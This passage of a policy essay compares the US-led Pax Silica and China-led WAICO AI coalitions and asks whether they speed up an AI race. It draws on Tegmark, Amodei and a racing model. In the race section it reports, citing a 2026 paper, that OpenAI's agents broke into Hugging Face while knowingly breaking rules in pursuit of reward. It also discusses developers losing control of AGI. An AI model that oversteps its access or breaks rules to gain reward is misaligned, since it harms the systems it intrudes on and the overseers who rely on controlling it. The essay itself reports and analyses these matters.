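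Kazakhstan has bargaining power because Washington wants its critical minerals. Its membership of both groups still caused alarm in Washington, according to Martina, and appears to be one reason for the draft letter telling partners to choose. The State Department wrote in the draft that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. In September, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service, cited reports that Kazakhstan was being asked to decide. A month later, RUSI still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both groups.

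Ratifying the WAICO treaty will be a harder choice for Kazakhstan than the two signatures were, because ratification would bring legal duties once the treaty is in force. A government that wanted to please both sides could leave the treaty unratified.

Hedging is a reasonable response to both powers' behaviour. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that governments should have to bet on President Trump's policies, which may not last. El-Taher (2026) writes in *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* that countries that rely on American-linked infrastructure may face American limits on chips and on dealing with Chinese companies, while China offers open models, training and help with infrastructure. China's offer may not last either. Reuters reported in August that Beijing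 was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models.

### The swing states

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Feldstein warned that the T-12 would leave out swing states in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, the regions he saw as the battlegrounds of digital competition. He thought a looser and broader coalition might be wiser. Pax Silica is close to this, with more than twice as many members as the T-12, but its record in the three regions is mixed.

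| Region | In Pax Silica | In WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | None | 13: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Southeast Asia | 2: Philippines, Singapore | 7: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | 5: Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

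Feldstein looks right about Africa and Southeast Asia, where China has signed up far more governments than the United States, including Indonesia and Kenya, two of the swing states on his list. In Latin America, the US-led group has more members than WAICO, although Brazil, the largest country in the region, joined WAICO. Three of WAICO's other four members there were already hostile to the United States or at odds with it.

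By August, Pax Silica had no African member, although several African states have the minerals it wants. A democracy test can't explain this, because Pax Silica has none, and South Africa and Senegal would have passed the old one anyway. The reason seems to be either how Washington chose its partners or how little it had to offer African states. Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica AI* (2025) quotes Durante, a scholar at the National University of Singapore, who expected a small founding group to coordinate more easily on sensitive issues, with an "outer ring" of contributors around it. Durante thought the group's expansion would depend on whether it developed real mechanisms such as financing, common standards or joint procurement.

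Kenya might have signed the WAICO treaty even if it had been invited to Pax Silica, as Kazakhstan did. If Washington sends the draft letter and stands by it, a swing state would have to give up China's offer to accept the American one, and many would probably refuse. Feldstein worried that a club would ignore these states, but giving them an ultimatum could also lose their support.

### What governments do after signing

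Countries give up little by signing up to either group, so the lists of signatories are weak evidence that two blocs exist. Better evidence would come from what governments buy, which technical standards they adopt and how they vote, though neither group has a voting record.

The American AI export programme has at least some written rules for procurement. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, American-made parts should account for at least 51% of a package's hardware value, and the models should come from companies under American majority ownership and control. Companies from "countries of concern" may not take part, and sellers may not include open-weight models from those countries, which rules out DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi.

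These rules bind the sellers, so a ministry in Nairobi or New Delhi could buy an American package and run Qwen on another machine. The rules also don't treat WAICO as a bloc. The South China Morning Post reports that the countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. All but North Korea are in WAICO, but more than 30 other members are not on the list. GPPi reads the programme as open in principle to companies from other foreign countries, so a Brazilian or Indonesian firm could have a role in an American package. Washington's purchasing rules are therefore much less strict than its draft letter.

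Joint declarations offer a little evidence about diplomacy. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Kenya, all now in WAICO, as well as Australia, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore, all now in Pax Silica. The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The future members of Pax Silica were therefore divided, and many of them sided with China against the United States, which would later lead their group. The statement came ten months before Pax Silica, so it can't be used to judge whether joining has changed any country's behaviour.

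In 2026 a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI produced another declaration. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsements, including 16 of Pax Silica's 26 states but only four of WAICO's 37 (Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal). This difference gives some support to the idea of two camps. But neither the United States nor China is on the list, and nor are India, Israel, Qatar or the UAE, four of the states closest to Washington on AI supply chains. Most Pax Silica states endorsed the declaration even though the United States, which leads the group, did not, so they did not act as a disciplined bloc.

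Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed the WAICO treaty and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which includes the United States and is hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to that partnership for developing countries. The treaty did not require the three governments to leave the partnership, and so far they have stayed.

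## Do rival coalitions speed up an AI race?

Even loose groups like Pax Silica and WAICO could do harm if they convinced Washington and Beijing that each had to build the most powerful AI before the other. The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, and the superintelligence, far beyond human ability, that might follow. A coalition designed to build such AI first could push its rival to try too, and both might then neglect safety.

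### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group works on AI safety, made this charge in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month that Amodei proposed the entente. Amodei wanted democracies to secure their chip supply, block their adversaries' access to it, and gain an advantage by "scaling quickly". Tegmark takes that phrase to mean racing to build AGI.

Tegmark argues that if the West races, China is virtually certain to race too, and both will cut corners on safety to win. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finished first would lose control of it and everyone would suffer. He calls this a "suicide race", unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. If he is right, it wouldn't matter whether the winner was a democracy, because its elected leaders would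 not control the AGI.

The argument depends on developers being unable to control AGI when it arrives. Tegmark says that most work on making chatbots behave trains them not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) provides some newer support for his view. It cites investigations of OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Developers can't fully control the agents they have now, but that doesn't settle whether they will learn to control stronger ones in time. Tegmark judges from the state of research that they won't, though he can't prove it.

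Amodei also accepts that smarter-than-human AI could escape human control, but he expects to avoid this. He worries more than Tegmark about what autocracies would do with AI they could control. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is the more likely disaster can therefore accept much of Tegmark's reasoning and still want democracies to develop such AI first.

Tegmark proposes instead that both countries press ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs, and hold back AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. Developers would have to quantify the risk, as manufacturers do for jet engines, which have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects each government to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as it did for medicines and aircraft. The United States and China could then align their rules and force the rest of the world to follow. But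 a government would hold AGI back out of self-interest only if it already shared his view of the danger. If it expected to control the first AGI, it would see a reason to hurry. Smaller countries might also object to rules imposed by two great powers as much as to rules imposed by one.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the wider problem a security dilemma. One state does something to protect itself, such as buying weapons or cutting off a rival's supplies. The rival can't be sure the move is defensive, so it responds in kind, which alarms the first state. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted to attack.

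Chip controls can easily work this way. Washington may withhold chips to stop the Chinese army from gaining an edge, while Beijing sees an attempt to keep China behind for good. A coalition increases the effect of the controls, because a country that could have turned to another supplier loses several at once.

AI also makes it harder for either side to tell how it compares with the other. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles, but have only imprecise ways to measure what an AI system can do. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. They may also be looking for different things. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a set of interviews and extracts, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab observes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical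 world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden leap in software. Each expectation suits what the country already has, and Qian doubts that either side would recognise what the other is building.

However, the dilemma is a misunderstanding only if neither side is trying to dominate. If China's government is determined to reach superintelligence first, American alarm is justified, and restraint by a coalition would not slow the race.

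### The model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race with a few equations. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

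Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so its level of safety depends on what the follower would choose to do.

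1. If the follower stays behind, the leader wins with safety s. The follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ.
3. The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. This simplifies to se ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if that ratio is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with only a brief explanation, and the algebra confirms it. This is the safest stable outcome. Lower levels of safety, down to Δ, can also be stable if the follower has already cut its precautions so far that the leader dare not increase its own.

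With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one in two. The follower gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and would get about the same by overtaking, so it has no reason to try.

| Change | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
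| Only enmity doubles | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Lead grows by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Lead doubles, enmity grows by half | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |

In this model, a coalition makes the race safer only if it widens the lead (Δ) proportionately more than it raises enmity (e). Tegmark and Amodei could both accept the formula, since Tegmark is worried about enmity and Amodei wants a larger lead.

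The enmity that matters here is the follower's, which for an American-led coalition means how much Beijing would mind an American victory. The coalition could reduce it by credibly offering to share AI's benefits with China, or increase it by talking of containment or imposing a broad ban on chips. Enmity also depends on what each government thinks the winner would gain. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the incentive to race is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. He says people who work on nuclear security find the idea of such an advantage hard to accept. If leaders came to share his doubts, they would fear second place less, and enmity would fall even without a treaty.

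Nobody can measure these quantities properly, but a rough comparison is possible. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, puts the Chinese lag behind the best American models at about half a year. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, two to four times as long. If months of lead translate directly into Δ, this plan would improve safety unless it also raised Beijing's enmity by the same factor. The model caps enmity at 1, so enmity above 0.5 can't even double. This favours the coalition, but only because of the cap. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a team could hate its rival enough to prefer a disaster, but they leave such cases out.

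### What the model leaves out

The AI race has more than two teams. Armstrong and colleagues find that each extra team increases the danger when capabilities are public. If enmity is 0.4 and capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.4, their formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. They think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. A coalition could do this by pooling its members' frontier projects, but Pax Silica doesn't, and the coalition Amodei proposes wouldn't either.

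The leading company's closest rival may also be American. Suppose a second American company trails the leader by only 0.05 but minds losing to it much less than Beijing would, so its enmity is 0.1. That company alone would hold the leader's safety to 0.5, and doubling the lead over China would not raise it. The published model leaves this out because it gives every team the same enmity, though Armstrong and colleagues mention varying enmity as a possible refinement.

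The model also leaves out verification, and its teams choose their precautions separately and can't make a deal. Secrecy seems to make the teams in the model safer, since they are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, but governments that want to agree on limits must be able to check each other's work, and the paper acknowledges that secrecy gets in the way of trust. The model therefore can't show whether a coalition makes an agreement more or less likely, which could matter more than the coalition's effect on the lead.

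Finally, the model assumes that the lead never changes during the race. But a follower can copy an AI model, smuggle chips, or learn to make its own, and a control that widens the lead this year might shrink it in ten years. Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. If so, the leader would always have to worry about the follower, and a model about who finishes first would be of limited use. Yet in the same paper the company describes something like a race when it calls 2026 a likely breakaway opportunity and warns that the chance may not last.

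### Moves and countermoves

Set side by side, the American and Chinese steps do look like action and reaction.

| Date | United States and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Washington starts tightening export controls (2018) | Government plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 (2017) |
| 2020–2021 | Cohen and Fontaine propose the T-12 (October 2020) | State-backed AGI projects start in Beijing (2020) and Wuhan (2021) |
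| October 2022 | Washington imposes broad limits on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | |
| October 2023 | Washington tightens the chip rules (17 October) | Xi announces GAIGI (18 October) |
| July 2025 | White House publishes its AI Action Plan (23 July) | Li Qiang proposes WAICO (26 July) |
| October–December 2025 | Seven states sign the Pax Silica Declaration; Washington allows some H200 sales (December) | Commerce ministry announces rare-earth licences (October), then suspends them (November) |
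| June–July 2026 | Pax Silica holds its second summit (25–26 June) | 29 countries sign the WAICO treaty (16 July) |
| August 2026 | Washington drafts a letter telling partners to choose | |
| November 2026 | Ten states sign the San Francisco Declaration (15 November) | Legislature ratifies the WAICO treaty (6 November) |

The announcements closest together in time are the least convincing evidence that one side was reacting to the other. No government writes an eleven-point initiative overnight or plans an international organisation in three days. Both announcements also came at large gatherings scheduled well in advance. CCTV.com's *Xi Jinping Answers the Questions of the AI Era with Three Metaphors* (2026) traces WAICO to a letter that Xi wrote to the first Shanghai conference in 2018, offering to develop AI together with other countries. The letter does predate the T-12, though a state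 broadcaster would naturally present the policy as China's own idea.

GAIGI's wording is better evidence of American influence on China's diplomacy than its timing is. Its lines against exclusive groups and coercive measures plainly respond to American policy. But a statement of principles doesn't bring powerful AI any closer. That would require companies or planners to act differently because of what the other side did.

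**Chip controls** are the one American move with good evidence of such an effect. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the consultant Kendra Schaefer says she thinks the controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the chips China already has, for instance through a national network that sends work to underused data centres. Companies adapted too. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's H800 chip for its V3 and R1 models. Nvidia had developed that chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules.

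Chinese developers became more frugal with compute, but probably not faster. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of the main constraints on building better models. The export controls have probably slowed China's frontier work and given its government a stronger reason to make chips at home.

The plan itself mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. This increase is harder to interpret, because both the controls and ChatGPT arrived between the two plans. In the same collection, the analyst Paul Triolo lists both as reasons why the new plan looks so different.

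Washington loosened its chip export controls in December 2025. If the controls were the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips, that drive should then have eased. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Beijing instead restricted imports of the H200 to protect its domestic chip industry. Either the government wanted that industry regardless of the controls, or it no longer trusted Washington to keep selling. If the reason was distrust, the security dilemma has already done some lasting damage that relaxing the controls won't quickly repair.

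The evidence that the coalitions themselves speed up the race is much weaker. Pax Silica has not visibly changed any country's export controls, and WAICO did not yet legally exist in November 2026. The clearest case of one group provoking the other's leader came after Kazakhstan joined both, when Washington drafted a letter in response. But this was competition for partners, and gaining a partner does not produce a better AI model.

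**American regulation** provides more evidence for Tegmark's view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said that "we are in an arms race with China", and describes a consensus in both parties that the United States must not lose. Politicians who think this way cut back rules that might slow companies down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and that OpenAI has used the contest with China to argue against particular regulations.

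Fear of China weakens caution about AI, at least in Washington, but American politicians expressed that fear long before Pax Silica or WAICO existed. Pax Silica could weaken caution elsewhere, since the AI Opportunity Statement asks governments to favour regulation that promotes growth. The effect has limits, because by the summer of 2026 Washington was licensing frontier models case by case.

### The coalition's reply

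Supporters of a coalition answer that the rivalry came first. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that China set its goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation in 2017. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its big programmes for the chip industry years before the American controls. This is a good answer to the claim that coalitions created the contest. It doesn't show that coalitions have no effect on the contest, since what the two sides did after 2017 could have made it more dangerous by 2026.

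They also argue that a secure leader has room to be careful, as the model predicts when Δ grows. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending the time on safety. Amodei's call for pacing rests on a similar idea. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. China would have to do nothing while its rival approached superintelligence, although states that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. The US government would also have to want to use the time for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

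The risk of war is the least certain of these. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

How the leader gets its lead also matters. It can slow the follower by denying it chips, or it can speed itself up. Both increase Δ, but speeding up brings AGI closer and leaves less time to learn how to control it. Slowing the follower doesn't bring AGI closer, although it may still raise enmity. Amodei's 2024 proposal combined the two. Tegmark's objection is much stronger against "scaling quickly" than against export controls, so part of it wouldn't apply to a coalition that only restricted chips.

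### Is China racing?

Both sides of this argument make assumptions about Beijing. Anthropic describes the Chinese government as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Tegmark predicts that it will race if the West does. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Official plans mostly support them. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's collection that the Five-Year Plan has one modest line on AGI, about exploring ways to develop it, and that the government's annual work report doesn't mention it. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which doesn't imply a humanlike mind. Even so, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

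The Chinese government's main aim is to get AI used. VandeHei reports a goal of integrating it across 90% of the economy by 2030, and Brookings describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption, and AI in cars, phones and robots. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, argued that American companies were the ones in a hurry. Xi has told officials not to rush in recklessly, but Tom's Hardware makes clear that he was warning provincial governments about a spending race, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of AGI.

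Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disagrees with this account. He calls AGI a top-priority project within the Communist Party's technology planning, and points to an institute for general AI that opened in 2020 with support from the Beijing city government and the science ministry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar platform in Wuhan, which a state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced in May 2021. The platform's immediate purpose was to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce, so even a project with AGI in its name was partly about adoption. Both projects began before the broad chip controls of 2022, so if they are evidence of a race, the coalitions didn't start it.

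The companies have become more ambitious than the plans. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is AGI. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap on AI that improves itself. By November, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

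The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that he takes these ambitions more seriously than most observers do, but he still sees the companies as fast followers. He says they expect to build on American work on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A follower with no plan to overtake puts less pressure on the leader, which is good according to the model. But such a follower may neglect its own safety research while waiting for an American solution that may not exist.

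The Party has also begun to discuss the danger openly. In mid-November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly improving AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, though the journal didn't call for a slowdown. On 27 November a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website asked that AI always remain under human control, and opposed any country putting its own security above that of others. It proposed building trust first through less sensitive work, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, none of which would slow a frontier developer.

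Tegmark's prediction has not come true so far. More than two years after his essay, and after several rounds of chip controls, there is no public sign of a Chinese crash programme for superintelligence. There is also little support for the claim that Beijing was already running one. China might be holding back only because it lacks the chips, not because it doesn't want to race, and its public statements would probably be much the same either way. Its decision to restrict imports of the H200 is some evidence against this. A government desperate to reach AGI first would have taken every good chip it could get, but Beijing chose to protect its own chipmakers, which suggests that it is preparing for a long contest.

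## Is either group hegemony in disguise?

Officials in Beijing say the United States wants hegemony in AI, and China's critics say much the same of Beijing. Chhabra told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies, and wants the world to depend on China's products while China depends on nobody's. Each group has a leader, but that alone is weak evidence of hegemony, because small countries have often benefited from a large one's leadership. The accusation is that one state writes rules that bind others more than they bind itself.

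### Why a dominant state might behave well

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave a well-known reason to welcome a leading country. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country steadied the world economy, with Britain no longer able to do so and the United States unwilling. In his view, a country had to keep its market open to imports, go on lending when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a panic.

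A dominant state may do such jobs out of self-interest. Suppose a worldwide defence against AI-run cyberattacks costs 10 and brings benefits worth 30. A country that receives 40% of the benefit gains 12, so it would pay the full cost if it had to. A country that receives 5% gains only 1.5 and will wait for someone else to pay. If every country were small, perhaps none would build the defence.

The argument works for things everyone can share, such as flood warnings, published AI models or repairs to common software. It works badly for chips, because whoever hands them out can choose who gets them and ask for something in return.

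The political scientist John Ikenberry explains in *After Victory* (2001) why a dominant state might accept limits on itself. A state that has just won a great war could force weaker ones to obey, but force is expensive and the advantage will fade. If the winner joins institutions that restrain it and give the weaker states a say, they have less reason to resist, and the order it built may outlast its lead. The weaker states also gain some protection against being bullied or abandoned. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. Even then the restraint was only partial, because Washington kept a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block its biggest decisions.

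These accounts suggest five questions for any group of states: who writes the rules, whether the rules bind the leader, whether members can block decisions, whether they can leave without losing much, and who gains materially. The first two come from the definition of hegemony. The next two matter because members can use votes and exits against a leader that breaks Ikenberry's bargain. The answer to the last shows whether the leader is supplying something that all can share or mainly selling its own products.

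### American rules behind Pax Silica

Washington convened the founding summit of Pax Silica, but its partners may have influenced the declaration. If the harsher version in NE Global was an early draft, somebody got the phrase about "countries or entities of concern" removed. But the declaration contains very few rules, so who wrote it matters less than who writes the export laws behind it, and the most important of those laws are American.

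These laws can apply far outside the country that makes them. According to *Future tech competition* (Huang and Guo, 2025), the US Commerce Department stated in guidance issued in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world may violate American export controls. A Brazilian company that installed these chips in São Paulo could therefore be breaking American rules it had no say in, which is close to a textbook case of writing rules for others. China claimed a similar reach for its rare-earth licences in October 2025, but suspended them a month later.

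The controls have also affected members' companies unevenly. Elcano says that ASML had to stop selling advanced lithography machines to China, and that South Korean firms restricted sales of memory chips and upgrades to their Chinese factories after direct American pressure. Yet in December 2025 Washington let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which Elcano considers a concession to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Security is a reason to guard the machines that make chips more closely than the chips themselves, but Washington could exempt an American company on its own, while its partners needed American approval for exceptions.

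Members of Pax Silica don't vote, so they can't block a decision, but they can decline to take part. The Philippines did this when it refused to let American law apply at New Clark City. Refusing works for a project on a member's own soil, but not against American rules on goods made abroad, such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

A member would face no legal penalty for leaving, but it would probably lose the priority given to allies in a crisis. Elcano expects the group to keep outsiders from controlling any bottleneck, so that a new ASML or TSMC could emerge only in close cooperation with the United States. If so, a country that left would find it hard to build the industry it needed to manage alone. However, Washington's power to punish is limited because American technology companies are unlikely to give up whole foreign markets willingly.

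American companies gain from all this, though their partners gain investment and better access to technology. In Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, the Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong argues that American dominance lies in the products themselves. Nvidia's processors run most large language models, Android and Apple systems run nearly all phones, and developers everywhere must accept the app stores' rules. Much of this dominance is ordinary commercial success, but it becomes hegemony when a government uses its companies' position to set terms for foreigners, as Washington did in its guidance on Huawei's chips.

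### A coalition that would set the terms

Amodei's plan is largely open about its aim. In 2024 he wrote that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Corr quotes this with approval in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025), along with Amodei's hope that isolated adversaries would eventually "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Corr wants Beijing to end its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India before it receives any benefits, and would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship.

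Outsiders would have no vote on these terms, so a coalition could be overbearing towards them even if it treated its members well. Members might have a vote, depending on the design. CNAS's 2020 plan, which gives each country one vote and makes decisions by consensus, comes close to the bargain Ikenberry describes. Amodei's design includes no comparable check on the United States.

### Beijing's response to Amodei

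Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China in another essay, published on 12 September 2026. He predicted that his measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. China's foreign ministry responded two days later. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

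On 9 September, China's commerce ministry used a harsher phrase, "technological hegemony". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was answering American accusations that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale. News reports have also attached the phrase to this exchange. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, writes that the ministry was describing the essay, but the essay appeared three days after the remark.

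The ministry complained of a double standard. It called distillation a normal practice, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. A government does apply a double standard if it punishes foreigners for what it lets its own companies do. But the two cases differ somewhat, because developers who publish open models generally let others learn from them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

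*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites three Chinese researchers who criticised the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, found it contradictory to admit that a slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that alarm is good for business because people who believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

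Xiao's point about Anthropic's commercial interest is fair but doesn't refute the argument. Xiang's point matters more. Governments often bargain with a rival while trying to keep an advantage over it, so Amodei isn't contradicting himself. But a slowdown designed to leave the United States further ahead would have very unequal effects, and Beijing would have little reason to accept it without something in return.

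Some Western writers share Liu's suspicion of the companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. The advertisement, addressed to the new president, read "America Must Win the AI War". If the companies promoted the race because it served them, much of the material gain from American leadership may go to their shareholders rather than to Americans in general.

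*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs response to an earlier essay by Amodei, distinguishes autocratic governments from aggressive ones. It argues that a government can repress its own citizens without threatening anyone abroad, and that the United States, judged by its wars and interventions, is a much greater threat to other countries than China is.

This is a useful distinction, because repression at home doesn't by itself make a country dangerous to its neighbours. But the writer also calls China far more trustworthy than the United States, which is hard to reconcile with China's conduct in the South China Sea. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled for the Philippines in a dispute over those waters, and China rejected the ruling. The United States had likewise rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in favour of Nicaragua. The Philippines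 is now in Pax Silica, which the United States leads, and Nicaragua is in WAICO, which China leads.

### How voluntary is membership?

Supporters of an American-led coalition can reply that nobody has to join. Amodei writes that each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Pax Silica's signatories accept no legal duties. This is a good answer to the claim that Washington commands its partners. Canada and France have not signed the declaration but remain American allies in NATO.

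A country's consent means less when it has no other source of advanced chips, because it has more to lose by refusing. Both Amodei's plan and Washington's draft letter would increase that loss. Zhang (2026), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, warns of the burden on third countries if American and Chinese systems drift further apart. Companies may have to meet two sets of technical standards, and countries such as Australia may have to run both powers' technology side by side.

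Zhang also explains that coercion tends to lose force with use, because a target whose dependence is exploited works harder to end it. A leading power that expects this has a self-interested reason to accept limits while it is still ahead, as Ikenberry would advise.

### China's weight in WAICO

China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its agreement. Guo stressed all three points in the remarks Cao and Sun quote. According to Xinhua, Kazakhstan's president said at the launch that he appreciated China's leadership.

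On paper, WAICO's voting rule protects the other members from China. If all 38 members voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. WAICO had 13 African members in August, enough to block any Chinese proposal if they voted together. China would need 12 allies to block a proposal it disliked. Pax Silica gives its members no comparable protection.

A government that hopes for a Chinese loan may hesitate to vote against Beijing. If most contributions and gifts came from China or its companies, the organisation's staff would also have reason to avoid displeasing them. China has an early advantage too, since it may need only two other ratifying members to settle the rules of procedure.

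The agreement binds China as it does the other members, but it constrains China little because members' strongest obligation is to pay a subscription. A Council decision that China opposed and then obeyed would be better evidence against hegemony.

A member can leave WAICO with a year's notice, but it may need much longer to stop using Chinese technology, depending on what it has bought. An open model, once downloaded, keeps working after a quarrel with Beijing because the file is on the user's own computers. Global Times puts downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, and Beijing can't recall those copies. Data centres and networks, however, need parts, updates and engineers. Elcano expects countries outside the American system to buy Chinese hardware and adapt to its design. Chinese developers can switch between chip designs within months, but most WAICO members lack engineers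 with comparable skills.

Di Dongsheng, an influential Chinese scholar who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, wants China to use this opening. In *China's AI Strategy*, he urges China to approach AI markets in third countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality, winning them as cheaply as possible and even at a loss. Di often talks with Chinese officials, but his advice is not government policy.

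A Chinese company could make customers dependent on it by selling below cost. Customers would benefit at first, but competitors would withdraw, and customers would train their staff and write their software around the company's product. Once they had lost their bargaining power, the company could raise its prices, or the Chinese government could attach conditions to further supplies.

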